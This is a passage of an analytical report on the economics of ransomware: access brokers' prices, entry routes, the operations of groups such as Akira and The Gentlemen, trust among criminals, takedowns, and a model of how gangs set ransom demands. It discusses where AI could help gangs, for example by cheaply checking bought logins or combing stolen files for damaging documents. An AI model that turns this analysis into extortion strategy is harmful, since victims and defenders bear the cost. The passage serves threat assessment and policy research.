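The brokers' 1.7% share suggests that gangs are not short of access, at least the kind that brokers commonly sell. The true share could be higher, since Chainalysis can't trace every payment and some RAMP listings offered access in return for a cut of the proceeds. But even if brokers received five times as much, they would get less than a tenth of what gangs collect.

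Prices may also be low because buyers can't tell a good login from a useless one. They will then pay only what an average login is worth, and the average may be poor. Darkweb IQ describes an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory", presumably meaning logins that open too little of the network or belong to companies with little to extort. It says that verified access with high privileges still commands a premium. A glut alone also doesn't fit the volume data well. Darkweb IQ counted 646 private offers of access in January 2025, 1,127 in June, and 675 in January 2026. Offers grew by only 4% over the year, yet Darkweb IQ's average price in early 2026 was about a third below the 2025 average from SANS. If those two averages are comparable, worse logins or weaker demand probably account for some of the fall.

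So cheap access is probably plentiful but often poor, while good access is scarcer. None of these sources followed a batch of listings to see how many led to a ransom, which would settle whether this is true. The difference matters for AI because checking a login also costs money. Suppose that checking a login takes $500 of a hacker's time, that one cheap login in 20 gives a gang control of a useful network, and that a verified login at $6,400 does so half the time.

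| | 20 cheap logins at $439 | 2 verified logins at $6,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $8,780 | $12,800 |
| Checking by hand, at $500 each | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost per useful network | $18,780 | $13,800 |
| Cost if AI cuts checking to $50 each | $9,780 | $12,900 |

A gang whose hackers check logins by hand does better to buy verified access, but cheap automated checking makes the poor listings a better buy. Logins that nobody wanted then become a supply of victims. This matches Herley's result, since the AI system has lowered the cost of a mistake. His proposal that defenders create convincing decoys, such as fake accounts that lead nowhere, also applies. Decoys would make each real login harder to find, but they would work less well against an attacker who can check them at almost no cost.

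One case suggests that a ransomware gang will pay much more for access to a specific, well-defended organisation than for whatever access happens to be for sale. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of any ransom in exchange for access through his work computer. That is nearly nine times the 1.7% that brokers receive overall.

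Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, thinks more gangs will have to make such offers. It estimates that 99% of the ransomware market used to be purely opportunistic. Gangs bought access, used stolen passwords or exploited known weaknesses, so their victims were more or less random. As profits shrink, Coveware expects gangs to pay more for access and look for large companies that can pay enough to cover the expense. It also warns that this strategy may be unprofitable, because large companies increasingly refuse to pay.

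### How intruders got in during 2026

Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* ranks the entry routes in its cases from the second quarter of 2026, without giving percentages. Phishing and social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, returned to first place. Remote access compromise, which accounted for more than half of cases in the third quarter of 2025, declined but remained important. The use of stolen credentials kept rising, while the exploitation of software vulnerabilities fell. Entry through suppliers was less common.

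Attackers often get in by abusing the ordinary ways companies decide who may log in. They persuade a help desk to reset a password, or an employee to approve a connected application, and the intrusion then looks like normal work. An AI system that excels at finding new software flaws would have helped little with these leading routes, but one that writes or speaks persuasively might have helped a lot.

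Coveware sees only the victims who hire it, so other samples may differ. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and cybersecurity leaders in 17 countries. Among attacks that began with an exploited vulnerability, stolen credentials or password guessing, victims said 38% started in exposed applications and systems, 30% in user devices, 21% in firewalls and 8% in VPNs. These figures leave out phishing, and they count an exposed application the same way whether the attacker found a flaw in it or had the password. The survey therefore doesn't contradict Coveware's ranking, although its results sound more technical.

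The route also depends on the victim's size. Larger companies more often face targeted attacks on their staff and login procedures, while smaller ones are more often breached through unpatched software and poorly protected remote access. In the second quarter of 2026, 75.8% of Coveware's cases involved organisations with 11 to 10,000 employees. The median victim had 750 employees, up from 362 in the third quarter of 2025. This fits Coveware's expectation that gangs would move towards larger targets, though the median can shift a lot between quarters.

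### Silent Ransom's calls and office visits

Silent Ransom, also known as Luna Moth, steals confidential files with little hacking and threatens to publish them. Its recent campaigns have mainly targeted well-known law firms. According to Coveware, its members phone employees, pose as the firm's IT department or an outside help desk, and persuade the employees to hand over credentials or let them control a computer remotely. In some recent cases, people posing as IT staff walked into law offices and got access to workstations by claiming to be doing routine maintenance. They could then copy files without getting past the firm's defences against outside attackers.

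Calls and visits cost more than sending a million emails, and a visit adds the risk of arrest on the spot. They make sense only if the group chooses its victims well. Suppose a failed attempt costs the group $50,000 and a success nets $2 million. The group breaks even if one attempt in 41 succeeds. That rate is plausible for law firms because they are easy to identify and hold other people's secrets, and a handful of large payments in the quarter suggests that some have a great deal to lose. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who put effort into each victim need value that is both visible and concentrated in a few targets. Prominent law firms fit that description well.

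The limit on Silent Ransom is probably the number of people who can deceive victims convincingly, especially in person. AI voices might let the group make many more calls, but it would still need people to go into offices.

### Akira's surge in 2025

The strongest evidence that technical access limits some gangs comes from the ransomware group Akira. According to Coveware, Akira used a vulnerability to carry out a record number of attacks in July and August 2025 and accounted for 34% of Coveware's cases that quarter. The expert likewise recalled that attacks jump when a new way in appears.

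A flaw of this kind can also help attackers sort potential victims. If mainly businesses use the vulnerable product, a search for it produces a list of organisations that are open to attack and likely to have some money. In Herley's terms, a larger share of candidates is viable and each attempt costs less. Coveware says that Akira's approach was cheap, led to lower demands and got a higher share of victims to pay than average. So the surge probably brought in more money as well as more victims.

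Akira could use the opportunity only because it already had the organisation to do so. Coveware describes a substantial infrastructure and a long-standing policy of attacking as many companies as possible, whatever their size. A new gang with the same exploit might have run out of negotiators after a few dozen victims. The flaw may not explain the whole surge, since Darkweb IQ's count of access offers peaked in June and July and Akira's affiliates may have had more to buy. Coveware's figures are shares of its own cases, so some of Akira's 34% could have come at the expense of other gangs.

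By the second quarter of 2026, Akira's share of Coveware's cases had fallen to 8%, so the opportunity may have been temporary. AI that regularly found such flaws could shorten the quiet periods between surges, unless companies patched faster in response. But gangs do not always need newly discovered flaws. The vulnerabilities that attackers exploited most in Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2025 were well known, and the victims had been slow to install the fixes or had installed them but left old passwords in place.

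Not every gang earned more by gaining more access. In the same quarter as Akira's surge, attackers in several high-profile campaigns stole data from large companies but earned little. Akira mostly broke into mid-sized companies, which are easier to disrupt and more likely to pay a modest ransom.

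## Infrastructure, staff, trust and staying in the network

Akira could use one software flaw to attack victims all summer because it already had servers, staff and a routine for handling victims. A new gang has to set up and maintain all three, working with partners who may cheat it and whom it can't take to court. Much of this work is routine business administration, and some of it is so boring that people quit.

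### The tedious work behind criminal services

In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues argue that much of cybercrime now consists of keeping services running for customers. They held eleven interview sessions with people who ran "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. They then searched for similar accounts in an archive of more than 70 million posts from 25 underground forums.

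The interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance. They dealt with servers that kept going down, answered angry customers and found new payment accounts when the old ones stopped working. One had to search for usable machines and check them every few hours. He left after almost a year because he had "lost all motivation". Other hackers gave him little credit for the work, because people mainly notice a service like this when it fails.

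Customers leave quickly when a booter stops working, so a few well-maintained services tend to grow while the others disappear. Newcomers often resell the capacity of an established booter instead of building their own. One provider said that 70% of his attack power came from other sites.

Collier and colleagues report that nobody had automated most of this work because the operators usually lacked the technical skill. The line between technical and non-technical steps is therefore blurry, since the businesses were short of people with the patience for tedious work, but ordinary programming could have done some of that work. It seems plausible, as Hughes and colleagues suggest, that AI could help such businesses grow by automating their boring work, but a capture-the-flag task would not measure that ability.

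But booters are small businesses that sell cheap products, and some of their operators fit the work around school. A ransomware affiliate who expects $100,000 from a victim can probably tolerate more boredom. The researchers also caution that hacker culture may matter less where established organised crime groups run the service.

### Cheap servers and thin margins

Dutch and Thai police closed the bulletproof host MaxiDed in May 2018 and seized seven years of its records. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses those records to check whether bulletproof hosting is as scarce and expensive as it sounds.

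MaxiDed ran a marketplace where outside merchants offered servers from legitimate hosting companies. The merchants stated which kinds of abuse they would allow, such as spam software or mass scanning of the internet. MaxiDed took 20% of each sale. Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company shut down their server, so most rented for short periods and treated servers as disposable.

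A server that customers were allowed to use for abuse cost 40% to 54% more than a comparable ordinary one, or about $150 instead of $100. Merchants listed 14,931 offers that explicitly allowed abuse, and customers bought only about 20% of them. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that demand, not supply, limited this market. The low markup is better evidence that servers were plentiful than the unsold offers are, because merchants copied many of those offers from hosting companies' websites and rented the server only after a customer had paid.

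MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over the seven years and made well under $280,000 in profit. Even if the profit had been $280,000, a 9% rise in costs would have eliminated it if MaxiDed could not pass the increase on to customers. The researchers therefore see raising operating costs as one of the few ways to hurt such a host, apart from closing the whole platform. Most of the other things MaxiDed depended on were easy to replace. Fifteen hosting companies supplied half of the abuse-permitting servers it sold, but its merchants used 394 companies in all. After PayPal became hard to use in 2015, customers paid through other services or in cryptocurrency.

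However, thin margins might not have driven the owners out of business. They also ran a file-sharing site, a major distributor of child sexual abuse material, on servers rented through MaxiDed. The site never paid its bills, and its debt of about $400,000 exceeded MaxiDed's entire profit. But the site earned much more than the hosting did, so the owners had a reason to keep MaxiDed open.

Higher hosting costs would also matter much less to a ransomware gang than to the host. Suppose the two affiliates in the invented case spent $1,000 on servers and kept $400,000 of the ransom. If the price of servers doubled, they would lose 0.25% of their income. Police could bankrupt one host by raising its costs, but its ransomware customers would readily pay another host more. MaxiDed's records are from before 2019 and cover many kinds of abuse, so they are weak evidence of what a large ransomware group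 now pays for its most important servers.

### Inside The Gentlemen

On 4 May 2026, the administrator of The Gentlemen, a ransomware-as-a-service group that appeared in mid-2025, admitted on criminal forums that somebody had leaked an internal database. A seller asked $10,000 for the full set and posted samples. Check Point (2026), a security company, thinks the leak probably came from a breach of 4VPS, a hosting provider that the group used.

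The Gentlemen ransomware group was already large. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) counts 328 victims that the group claimed between 1 January and 13 May 2026, about 10% of all publicly claimed ransomware victims worldwide. Only Qilin claimed more, with 17%. These counts come from the gangs' own announcements and usually miss victims who paid quickly.

Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) identifies nine accounts that exchange messages in the leaked chats. The administrator, zeta88, writes the ransomware and runs the servers and the affiliates' control panel. He also selects targets, assigns them to teams of two or three, manages payouts, and takes part in negotiations and attacks. One member searches for exposed company systems, another sorts stolen passwords and runs a powerful machine for guessing new ones, and others supply access or help with particular victims.

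Nine is probably too low a count for the whole operation. Check Point Research had about 44 megabytes, or roughly 0.3%, of a leak shown as 16 gigabytes in the seller's screenshot. A password file from the group's server lists at least 13 user names, though one person may have several. The researchers also collected ransomware samples from 29 attacks and found eight affiliate contact addresses in them. One address appears in ten of the attacks, another in seven and the administrator's own in four. If this small sample is typical, a few crews carry out most of the attacks.

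The two companies disagree about a person called hastalamuerte. Check Point Research thinks he is very likely zeta88 under another name, while KELA describes him as an access broker and says other members wait for him to supply networks. If Check Point is right, the group depends on one man for its software, its targets and some of its access. Check Point also says he learned the trade as an affiliate of Qilin.

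#### How the members chose victims

The members judged victims much as Herley's model predicts. According to KELA, one member told another to prefer targets in richer countries or Latin America and avoid those in India or Africa. A utility with $20 million in revenue could be a better victim than a manufacturer with $200 million, because an outage would put the utility under more pressure. The members also considered how valuable the data was, how likely they were to gain full control of the network, and how much a complete shutdown would hurt the victim.

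In April 2026 they stole files from a British software consultancy, including a document about its work for a Turkish company. They then attacked the Turkish company, using the document for some of their research on it.

The group may have had more access than it could use. In an earlier investigation, Check Point Research found more than 1,570 victims on a control server that one affiliate used, almost four times the 412 listed on the group's leak site. This looks like a backlog at a later step. But many of the 1,570 may have been too small to extort, and the server may also have been used for other crimes.

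#### What affiliates earn

Affiliates keep 90% of each ransom, compared with the 80% that Check Point gives as the industry standard. In one negotiation the group asked for $250,000 and settled for $190,000. The affiliates would share $171,000 of that, and the administrator would get $19,000 instead of the $38,000 he would get at the standard split.

He may accept half the usual fee because skilled affiliates are scarce, while malware and leak sites are plentiful. The shortage of capable intruders would then limit groups like his, and AI that lets less skilled people do their work would ease that limit. He may also be offering 90% because any new brand has to give affiliates better terms before they trust it. Checking whether established groups also raise affiliates' shares would distinguish the two explanations.

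#### The three-day control panel

The administrator told colleagues that he had built a management panel in three days with AI coding assistants, though he added that the user still has to understand and correct the code. Nobody has confirmed his account. He favoured Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, and told affiliates to ask an AI system their technical questions before asking in the group's chat. Answering such questions is the kind of dull support work that wore out the booter operators.

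The members had bigger plans that they do not seem to have carried out. One suggested renting computing power so that a model could search hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files for leads, but admitted that he had no idea how to do it. If it worked, the group could search the files from every theft for its next victim, as it did by hand with the consultancy's files.

Not hiring a programmer to build the panel probably saved the administrator little money. A programmer who earned $2,000 a month and needed three months would have cost $6,000, less than a third of the administrator's share of the $190,000 ransom. But the administrator would also have had to find a programmer and trust him with the design of the system. Not needing another person may have been worth more to him than the wages he saved.

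### Nine operators and Conti's payroll

Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups of its time, employed far more people. Somebody leaked its internal chats in early 2022, after it sided with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. From these chats, the journalist Brian Krebs put its salaried staff at between 65 and more than 100. Many low-level workers earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Krebs also found that they often burned out and left, so Conti had to keep recruiting. That fits what Collier and colleagues heard from booter operators, even though Conti was a much richer business.

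Most of the difference in size between The Gentlemen and Conti probably has simpler causes than AI. The Gentlemen leave much of the intrusion work to affiliates, buy some of their access and use many publicly available tools, while Conti paid programmers, testers and intruders as employees. The count of nine core operators for The Gentlemen also leaves out affiliates who never appear in the chats, so it is not comparable with Conti's payroll.

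A small core has the advantage that fewer members can expose it. If each member has a 1% chance per year of leaking the group's secrets or leading the police to it, a group of nine has about a 9% chance of being exposed in a year, and a group of 80 has about a 55% chance. AI could reduce this risk by letting gangs hire fewer people, even if it did not improve their attacks. A small group's suppliers can also expose it, as the Gentlemen's leak showed.

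### Trust between criminals

Criminals cannot sue a partner who keeps the money, and online they often do not know his name or where he lives. Lusthaus finds that they rely mainly on reputation and enforcement. Former offenders told him they preferred people they had already worked with or whom a trusted partner recommended. One said that a partner who had completed several good deals would be foolish to cheat, because he could earn more from future deals.

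Forums extend this to strangers. The more exclusive ones commonly admit a newcomer only if two members vouch for him, and may punish those members if he cheats. In a dispute, an arbitrator can examine chat logs and ban the losing party, which destroys the reputation attached to his nickname. For larger sales, a respected member can hold the buyer's money until the goods arrive, usually for a fee of 3% to 5% of the price.

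Criminals can fairly easily trust each other for a single sale, because a middleman can check whether a stolen database has arrived. A partnership that lasts for months is harder to protect, because a middleman can't easily check whether a partner will stay honest when a very large ransom comes in.

The ransomware group ALPHV BlackCat seems to have cheated one of its affiliates in 2024. Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims, suffered a ransomware attack in February, and its parent company later confirmed paying $22 million. In early March, someone who claimed to be the affiliate behind the attack complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV had kept the whole sum. The group then shut down and posted a notice that police had seized its site, but British police denied seizing it. The self-described affiliate said he still had the data, and another group later demanded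 money for it.

Nobody outside the group can verify the affiliate's account, but it makes financial sense. At a 20% share, ALPHV was due $4.4 million. Keeping everything would have gained it another $17.6 million, equal to its 20% fees from 176 future ransoms of $500,000. The FBI had disrupted the group in December 2023, so its managers may not have expected to collect that many. Lusthaus quotes the economist Douglass North's observation that cooperation is hard to sustain when there is an "endgame". A police operation can create an endgame if it leaves a group operating but unsure of its future.

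The Gentlemen arranged payment differently. KELA reports that affiliates negotiate ransoms and receive them in their own wallets, then pay 10% to the administrator, zeta88. An affiliate can therefore cheat zeta88, rather than the reverse. But on the $190,000 ransom, zeta88 could lose only $19,000, while an affiliate who waited for the group to pay him could lose $171,000. Zeta88 could also refuse to supply a dishonest affiliate with ransomware again. Check Point Research describes zeta88 paying cryptocurrency to members, so he may handle the money differently for attacks by his own team.

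The members treat reliable payment as something that sets groups apart. When they discussed rival programmes, zeta88 named only two he would consider joining. One was DragonForce, which he said paid people what it owed, although its software had a bad reputation. This suggests he valued honest payment above good software, at least if the software worked.

The need to be trusted limits newcomers more than established groups. A beginner who gets working malware from an AI system still lacks a record of years of honest dealing under one nickname. AI might let beginners manage with fewer partners or help them fake a history, and forums would then probably become stricter about whom they admit. Police can also damage a group's reputation directly, as they did with LockBit in 2024.

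### Days for extortion, months for espionage

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) measures how long intruders stay in a network before someone detects them, which it calls dwell time. The median was 14 days in its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. It was seven days, up from five, when the attackers announced the breach themselves, usually with a ransom note, and 122 days in espionage cases.

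The seven-day figure covers only attackers who got as far as making contact. If defenders caught a gang on its third day, the case falls in a different category. The figure is still a reasonable estimate of how long a successful extortionist needs, and it is close to the nine days in the invented manufacturer case.

An extortionist needs to stay in the network only until he sends the ransom note, so the same daily risk of detection affects him much less than it affects a spy. The table assumes this risk is constant.

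| Time in the network | Chance of staying undetected at 5% risk per day | At 0.3% risk per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 90% | 99% |
| 7 days | 70% | 98% |
| 122 days | 0.2% | 69% |

A ransomware gang can face a 5% daily risk of detection and still complete most of its attacks. A spy who wants similar odds over four months must reduce the daily risk to about 0.3%, which takes much more care. Tests of whether an AI system can hide in a network for months are therefore more relevant to espionage than to ransomware.

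Gangs still have to avoid detection during that week. The Gentlemen worked hard to disable security software, and their members kept asking each other for better tools. If AI shortened the work from seven days to two and the daily risk of detection stayed the same, the share of attacks that went undetected would rise from 70% to 90%. The gain would be smaller if a faster attack set off just as many alerts. But security staff need time to read an alert and act on it, so an attacker who finishes over a weekend might succeed despite setting off many alerts.

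Mandiant found cases in which one group passed its access to another in under 30 seconds. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a slower case, in which the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the first infection and later destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. Groups that exchange access this quickly probably have a standing arrangement, since strangers would need time to agree on a price. In such cases, speeding up the purchase of access would save almost no time in a week-long attack.

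### What takedowns did

Closing MaxiDed removed a major host, but Noroozian and colleagues expected its merchants to lose only the money MaxiDed owed them and move to another marketplace. Two merchants had supplied 89% of the offers that allowed abuse, and neither depended on MaxiDed. Sanctions can fail in a similar way. GreyNoise, which monitors internet traffic, found that the network of the host Stark Industries kept operating as the companies officially running it changed.

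Some hosts are harder to replace. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malicious networks, reports that bulletproof hosts which own everything from the building to the servers are declining but still relevant. Several gangs may depend on the same supplier. Intel 471, a threat intelligence company, describes one host whose network served campaigns involving LockBit, Conti and the banking malware Gozi. Losing that host could have interrupted all three at once, though probably only until their operators rented servers elsewhere.

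The best measurements come from booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, because researchers can count the attacks from outside. In December 2018 the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 booters and prosecutors charged several operators. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas, Clayton and Hutchings, 2019) found that attacks then fell by about a third for at least ten weeks, and that the operation changed the structure of the market for longer. When the forum HackForums closed its section for booter advertising in 2016, attacks were lower for about 13 weeks. Closures of single booters had shorter effects.

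Booters needed websites, and customers needed somewhere to find booters, but neither was scarce for long because the market replaced most of what it had lost within about three months. Cutting attacks by a third for ten weeks prevents about as many as would normally happen in three and a half weeks, or 6% of a year's total. To keep attacks down by a third all year, police would need about five operations as effective as the one in 2018.

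Collier and colleagues think repeated takedowns of booter services may work better than their reputation suggests. Critics call them "whack-a-mole" because the services reappear under new names, but each takedown forces the operators to rebuild servers, calm customers and replace payment accounts, which is the work that already makes them quit. AI that did the rebuilding for them would weaken this effect. Ransomware groups might also be harder to discourage than booter operators, since they can pay someone else to do this work.

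The leak from The Gentlemen is too recent to add much to these measurements. Their administrator dismissed the seller, promised new communication channels and storage, and then advertised improvements to the ransomware. KELA's victim count ends nine days after he admitted the leak, which is too soon to show whether affiliates left.

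## Negotiation and the victim's decision to pay

A ransomware gang that breaks into a network earns nothing unless the victim's directors decide to pay, and recent figures seem to show them refusing far more often. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* puts ransomware payments at $820 million in 2025, about 8% less than the $892 million of 2024. In 2025 the number of victims that gangs claimed on leak sites rose by 50%, to nearly 8,000 according to Poddar (2026), in *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses*. Chainalysis estimates that victims paid 28% of ransoms that year. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives 62.8% for 2024 and 78.9% for 2022. The median payment nevertheless rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025.

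If gangs attacked 50% more victims but earned no more money, then victims' refusal to pay limits gangs' income much more than the difficulty of gaining access does, though the figures only partly support this.

### More victims, but no more money

The 8% fall in 2025 will probably disappear as Chainalysis finds more payments. Its total for 2024 grew from $813 million to $892 million within a year of publication. The same growth would take the 2025 total to $900 million, which Chainalysis expects it to approach or exceed. So the gangs' income was roughly flat in 2025. It fell much more in 2024, from $1.25 billion the year before, as CryptoSlate's *Crypto ransomware revenue drops 35% to $813 million in 2024* reports.

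The payment rate is weaker evidence. Chainalysis derives the record low from the rise in claimed victims but doesn't define which victims it uses to calculate the rate. Leak sites are also a poor list of victims. Google's threat analysts Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues point out in *Ransomware Under Pressure* (2026) that gangs typically post only victims who refused to negotiate or broke off talks.

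In a hypothetical year, gangs attack 1,000 companies. Of these, 400 pay, and the gangs name only the other 600 on their leak sites. Dividing payers by listed victims gives 67%, although only 40% of the victims paid. The next year the gangs also attack 300 tiny firms that can't pay, and list them along with 100 invented victims. The original companies all make the same decision as before, and the 400 payers pay the same sums, but the list now has 1,000 names, so the calculated rate drops to 40%. The true rate also drops, from 40% to 31%, because there are now 1,300 real victims.

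Some of the growth in claimed victims seems to come from smaller targets and false claims. Sadayappan and colleagues find that a growing share of listed victims have fewer than 200 employees. They also describe groups that invented victims or reposted old ones, and a group called FunkSec that briefly topped the rankings, largely through minor website break-ins. Coinspeaker's *Ransomware Extortion Falls 35% in 2024 Crackdowns and Resistance Rise*, citing an earlier Chainalysis report, says that up to 68% of the victims LockBit listed were false. More refusals to pay would also lengthen the lists, even if the number of attacks stayed the same. If 100 of the 400 payers in the example had refused, the gangs would have listed 700 victims instead of 600.

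Chainalysis's earlier estimate is another reason for doubt. CryptoSlate reported in early 2025 that, according to Chainalysis, 30% of victims had paid in 2024. The other figure for 2024 is 62.8%, so the two can't describe the same group of victims. The 2025 rate is close to 30% but less than half of 62.8%, so whether the rate fell sharply that year depends on which 2024 figure is used.

The higher median doesn't show that payers gave more, either. If six victims pay $10,000 and four pay $100,000, the median payment is $10,000. If five of the small payers refuse the next year, the median becomes $100,000 while the total falls by 11%. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* instead attributes the higher median to gangs that concentrate on larger victims. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* attributes it to victims who hope that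 a larger sum will persuade the criminals to delete their data. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the growing share of small companies on leak sites, unless small companies rarely pay.

The flat income is the most reliable part of this evidence. If the additional names on leak sites belong to real victims, many more break-ins brought in almost no more money. If many of them are companies that would once have paid, refusals held income down. In either case, payment is a more important limit than access. The comparison would be uninformative only if the gangs invented most of the additional names. The number of claimed victims has not fallen back since. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counts 2,122 listed victims in the first quarter of 2026, the second-highest first quarter on record.

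Refusing to pay limits the gangs' income much more than it limits the damage. Chainalysis cites an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused about $2.5 billion in harm. That is about three times what all ransomware groups together received that year.

### Why 15% and 48% can both be right

Companies that deal with victims directly have better information than leak sites, but each sees a different group of victims. Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19% of the company's cases ended in payment in the second quarter of 2026, down from 36% two years earlier and the lowest rate it has recorded. When attackers stole data without encrypting anything, 15% of victims paid.

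These percentages probably come from about 99 cases. The figures in Coveware's breakdown of its cases by industry and company size match whole numbers out of 99 (35.4% is 35 cases, 22.2% is 22 and 17.2% is 17). If the payment rate covers the same cases, about 19 clients paid. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily move the rate by four points, so the fall from 23% in the previous quarter is weak evidence of a real decline. The longer decline is more convincing, since the rate averaged 30% over the five quarters from the start of 2024 and 22% over the next five.

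A few payments can also distort the averages. Coveware's mean payment rose by 176% in the quarter to $1.88 million, while its median halved to $150,000. Nineteen payments with that mean would total about $36 million, and if 16 of them were close to the median, the other three would average about $11 million. Coveware attributes the increase in the mean mainly to law firms that paid Silent Ransom, the group that uses phone calls to get access to their files.

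In Sophos's 2026 survey, attackers encrypted the data of 1,214 organisations, and 48% of these paid, a much higher rate than Coveware's 19%. Another 944 organisations suffered an attack, but most of them stopped it before encryption. If none of those 944 paid, the rate among all 2,158 attacked organisations was 27%, which is much closer to Coveware's.

| Source | Who is counted | Share who paid | Median payment |
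|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Not defined, but depends on leak-site claims | 28% | $59,556 |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | All its cases | 19% | $150,000 |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Cases with data theft alone | 15% | Not given |
| Sophos, 2026 survey | Organisations with encrypted data | 48% | $769,000 |
| Sophos, 2026 survey, recalculated | All organisations attacked | About 27% | $769,000 |
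| Dutch police and a response firm, 2019–2022 | 430 victims | 28% | €35,000 |

Several other differences could explain the remaining gap. Sophos surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, while 23% of Coveware's cases involved organisations with 100 employees or fewer and 19% involved organisations with more than 10,000. Coveware advises its clients to plan on not paying, and warns that its cases are not a representative sample of the market. The Dutch figures, which The Record reports, come mostly from people who went to the police.

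A company judging whether its attackers are likely to give up needs the payment rate among victims like itself, while the rate that matters to a gang covers everyone it has spent time attacking. None of these sources counts the many intrusions that defenders stopped before anyone demanded money and that the victim never thought of as ransomware, so the gang's rate is probably lower than any in the table.

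### How much a gang should demand

The payment rate also depends on what the gang asks for. A higher demand brings in more from each payer but loses some payers. Let F(r) be the share of victims who would pay less than r. A gang that demands r from everybody and never bargains earns, on average:

income per victim = r × (1 − F(r))

In the simplest case, victims' limits are spread evenly between zero and some maximum V. Then F(r) is r/V, and the income per victim, r × (1 − r/V), is highest when r is V/2. Half the victims pay, and the gang earns V/4 per victim. If the gang knew each victim's limit, it could demand that amount, and every victim would pay. It would then earn the average limit, V/2, per victim. In this case, researching victims can at most double the gang's income.

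A gang with only partial knowledge of a victim's limit gets only part of the gain. In the table, V is $1 million, and an added case shows a gang that can tell only whether a victim's limit is above or below $500,000.

| What the gang knows | What it demands | Share who pay | Income per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall range | $500,000 | 50% | $250,000 |
| Which half the victim is in | $250,000 or $500,000 | 75% | $312,500 |
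| Each victim's limit | The limit | 100% | $500,000 |

The gang in the first row deliberately demands an amount that half its victims won't pay. It could get 90% of victims to pay by demanding $100,000, but it would then earn an average of only $90,000 per victim. A low payment rate therefore doesn't prove that a gang is doing badly.

Many real victims would refuse at any price, because they can restore their files or object to paying criminals. If 60% refuse at any price and the rest have limits spread evenly up to $1 million, the most profitable single demand is still $500,000. One victim in five pays, close to Coveware's 19%, and the gang earns an average of $100,000 per victim. If the gang knew each victim's limit and demanded exactly that amount, it would again earn twice as much, $200,000 per victim.

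The factor of two depends on the even spread of what victims would pay. Suppose 100 victims would pay up to $10,000, ten would pay up to $100,000 and one would pay up to $1 million. A gang that demanded the same amount from everyone could collect at most $1.11 million. A gang that knew each victim's limit could collect $3 million, or 2.7 times as much. Actual ransoms are very unequal, so better knowledge of victims' limits could be worth more than the simple case implies.

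Gangs already know a lot about victims' finances. Sophos found a median ransom demand of $140,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) cites an analysis of Conti's negotiations in which the attackers looked up victims' finances in public sources and adjusted their demands. An AI system could do this research faster, but it would only slightly improve the gang's estimate of what a victim can pay. Attackers paid Angelo Martino for victims' insurance limits and negotiating plans, which public sources don't contain.

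AI could help a gang more by raising the most that victims will pay than by estimating it. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that some groups now analyse stolen files to make specific threats about what publication would do. Others contact the victim's employees and customers. If such threats doubled every victim's limit, the gang's income would double even with the crudest pricing, and the gain would have no ceiling like the one on gains from research. Finding the three documents in half a million that would ruin a company is slow work for a crew that doesn't speak the language well, but current AI systems do it cheaply.

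### Backups decide whether, insurance and theft decide how much

The best data on victims' actual payment decisions come from the Netherlands. *Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, combined attacks reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and 2022 with the cases of an incident response firm. After removing duplicates, they had 481 successful attacks on companies, of which 382 had enough detail for their main analysis. They used a "hurdle" model, which first estimates whether a victim pays and then, for those who do, how much.

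Working backups had by far the largest effect on whether victims paid. GÉANT's summary of the research, *University of Twente Maps Decision-Making Process for Ransomware Victims*, says that victims with recoverable backups were 27.4 times less likely to pay. That figure is probably an odds ratio, the usual output of a statistical model of a yes-or-no decision. If so, a victim with a 50% chance of paying without backups would have about a 3.5% chance with them.

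Insurance and data theft had no clear effect on whether victims paid, but a large effect on how much they paid. According to the paper's summary, insured victims paid 2.8 times as much and victims of data theft 5.5 times as much. The paper's list of contributions gives 2.7 and 4.4, so the exact multiples shouldn't be relied on. Revenue had a surprisingly small effect. Each additional 1% of revenue was associated with 0.12% more ransom, so a company ten times as large paid only about a third more. Sophos's unadjusted medians rise far more steeply, from $50,000 in its lowest revenue band to $5.7 million in its highest. Part of the difference may be that the Dutch model compares companies with the same insurance and the same kind of attack. The Dutch ransoms were also mostly much smaller.

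Victims who called in the response firm were also more likely to pay. Companies that can't restore their files have the most reason to call for help, so this doesn't show that the firm persuaded them to pay.

Attackers look for backups and delete them, so the victim's decision to pay depends partly on the attackers' technical skill. In the invented manufacturer case, the affiliates missed one backup and the company restored half its systems. An AI system that found every backup could raise the payment rate without negotiating any better. It would be working against a trend, however, because in Sophos's figures the share of encrypted victims who recovered data from backups rose from 54% to 66% in a year. Since 48% paid, at least 14% must have both paid and used backups. Backups evidently often restore only some of what the company needs, or restore it too slowly.

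#### Does insurance help the attackers?

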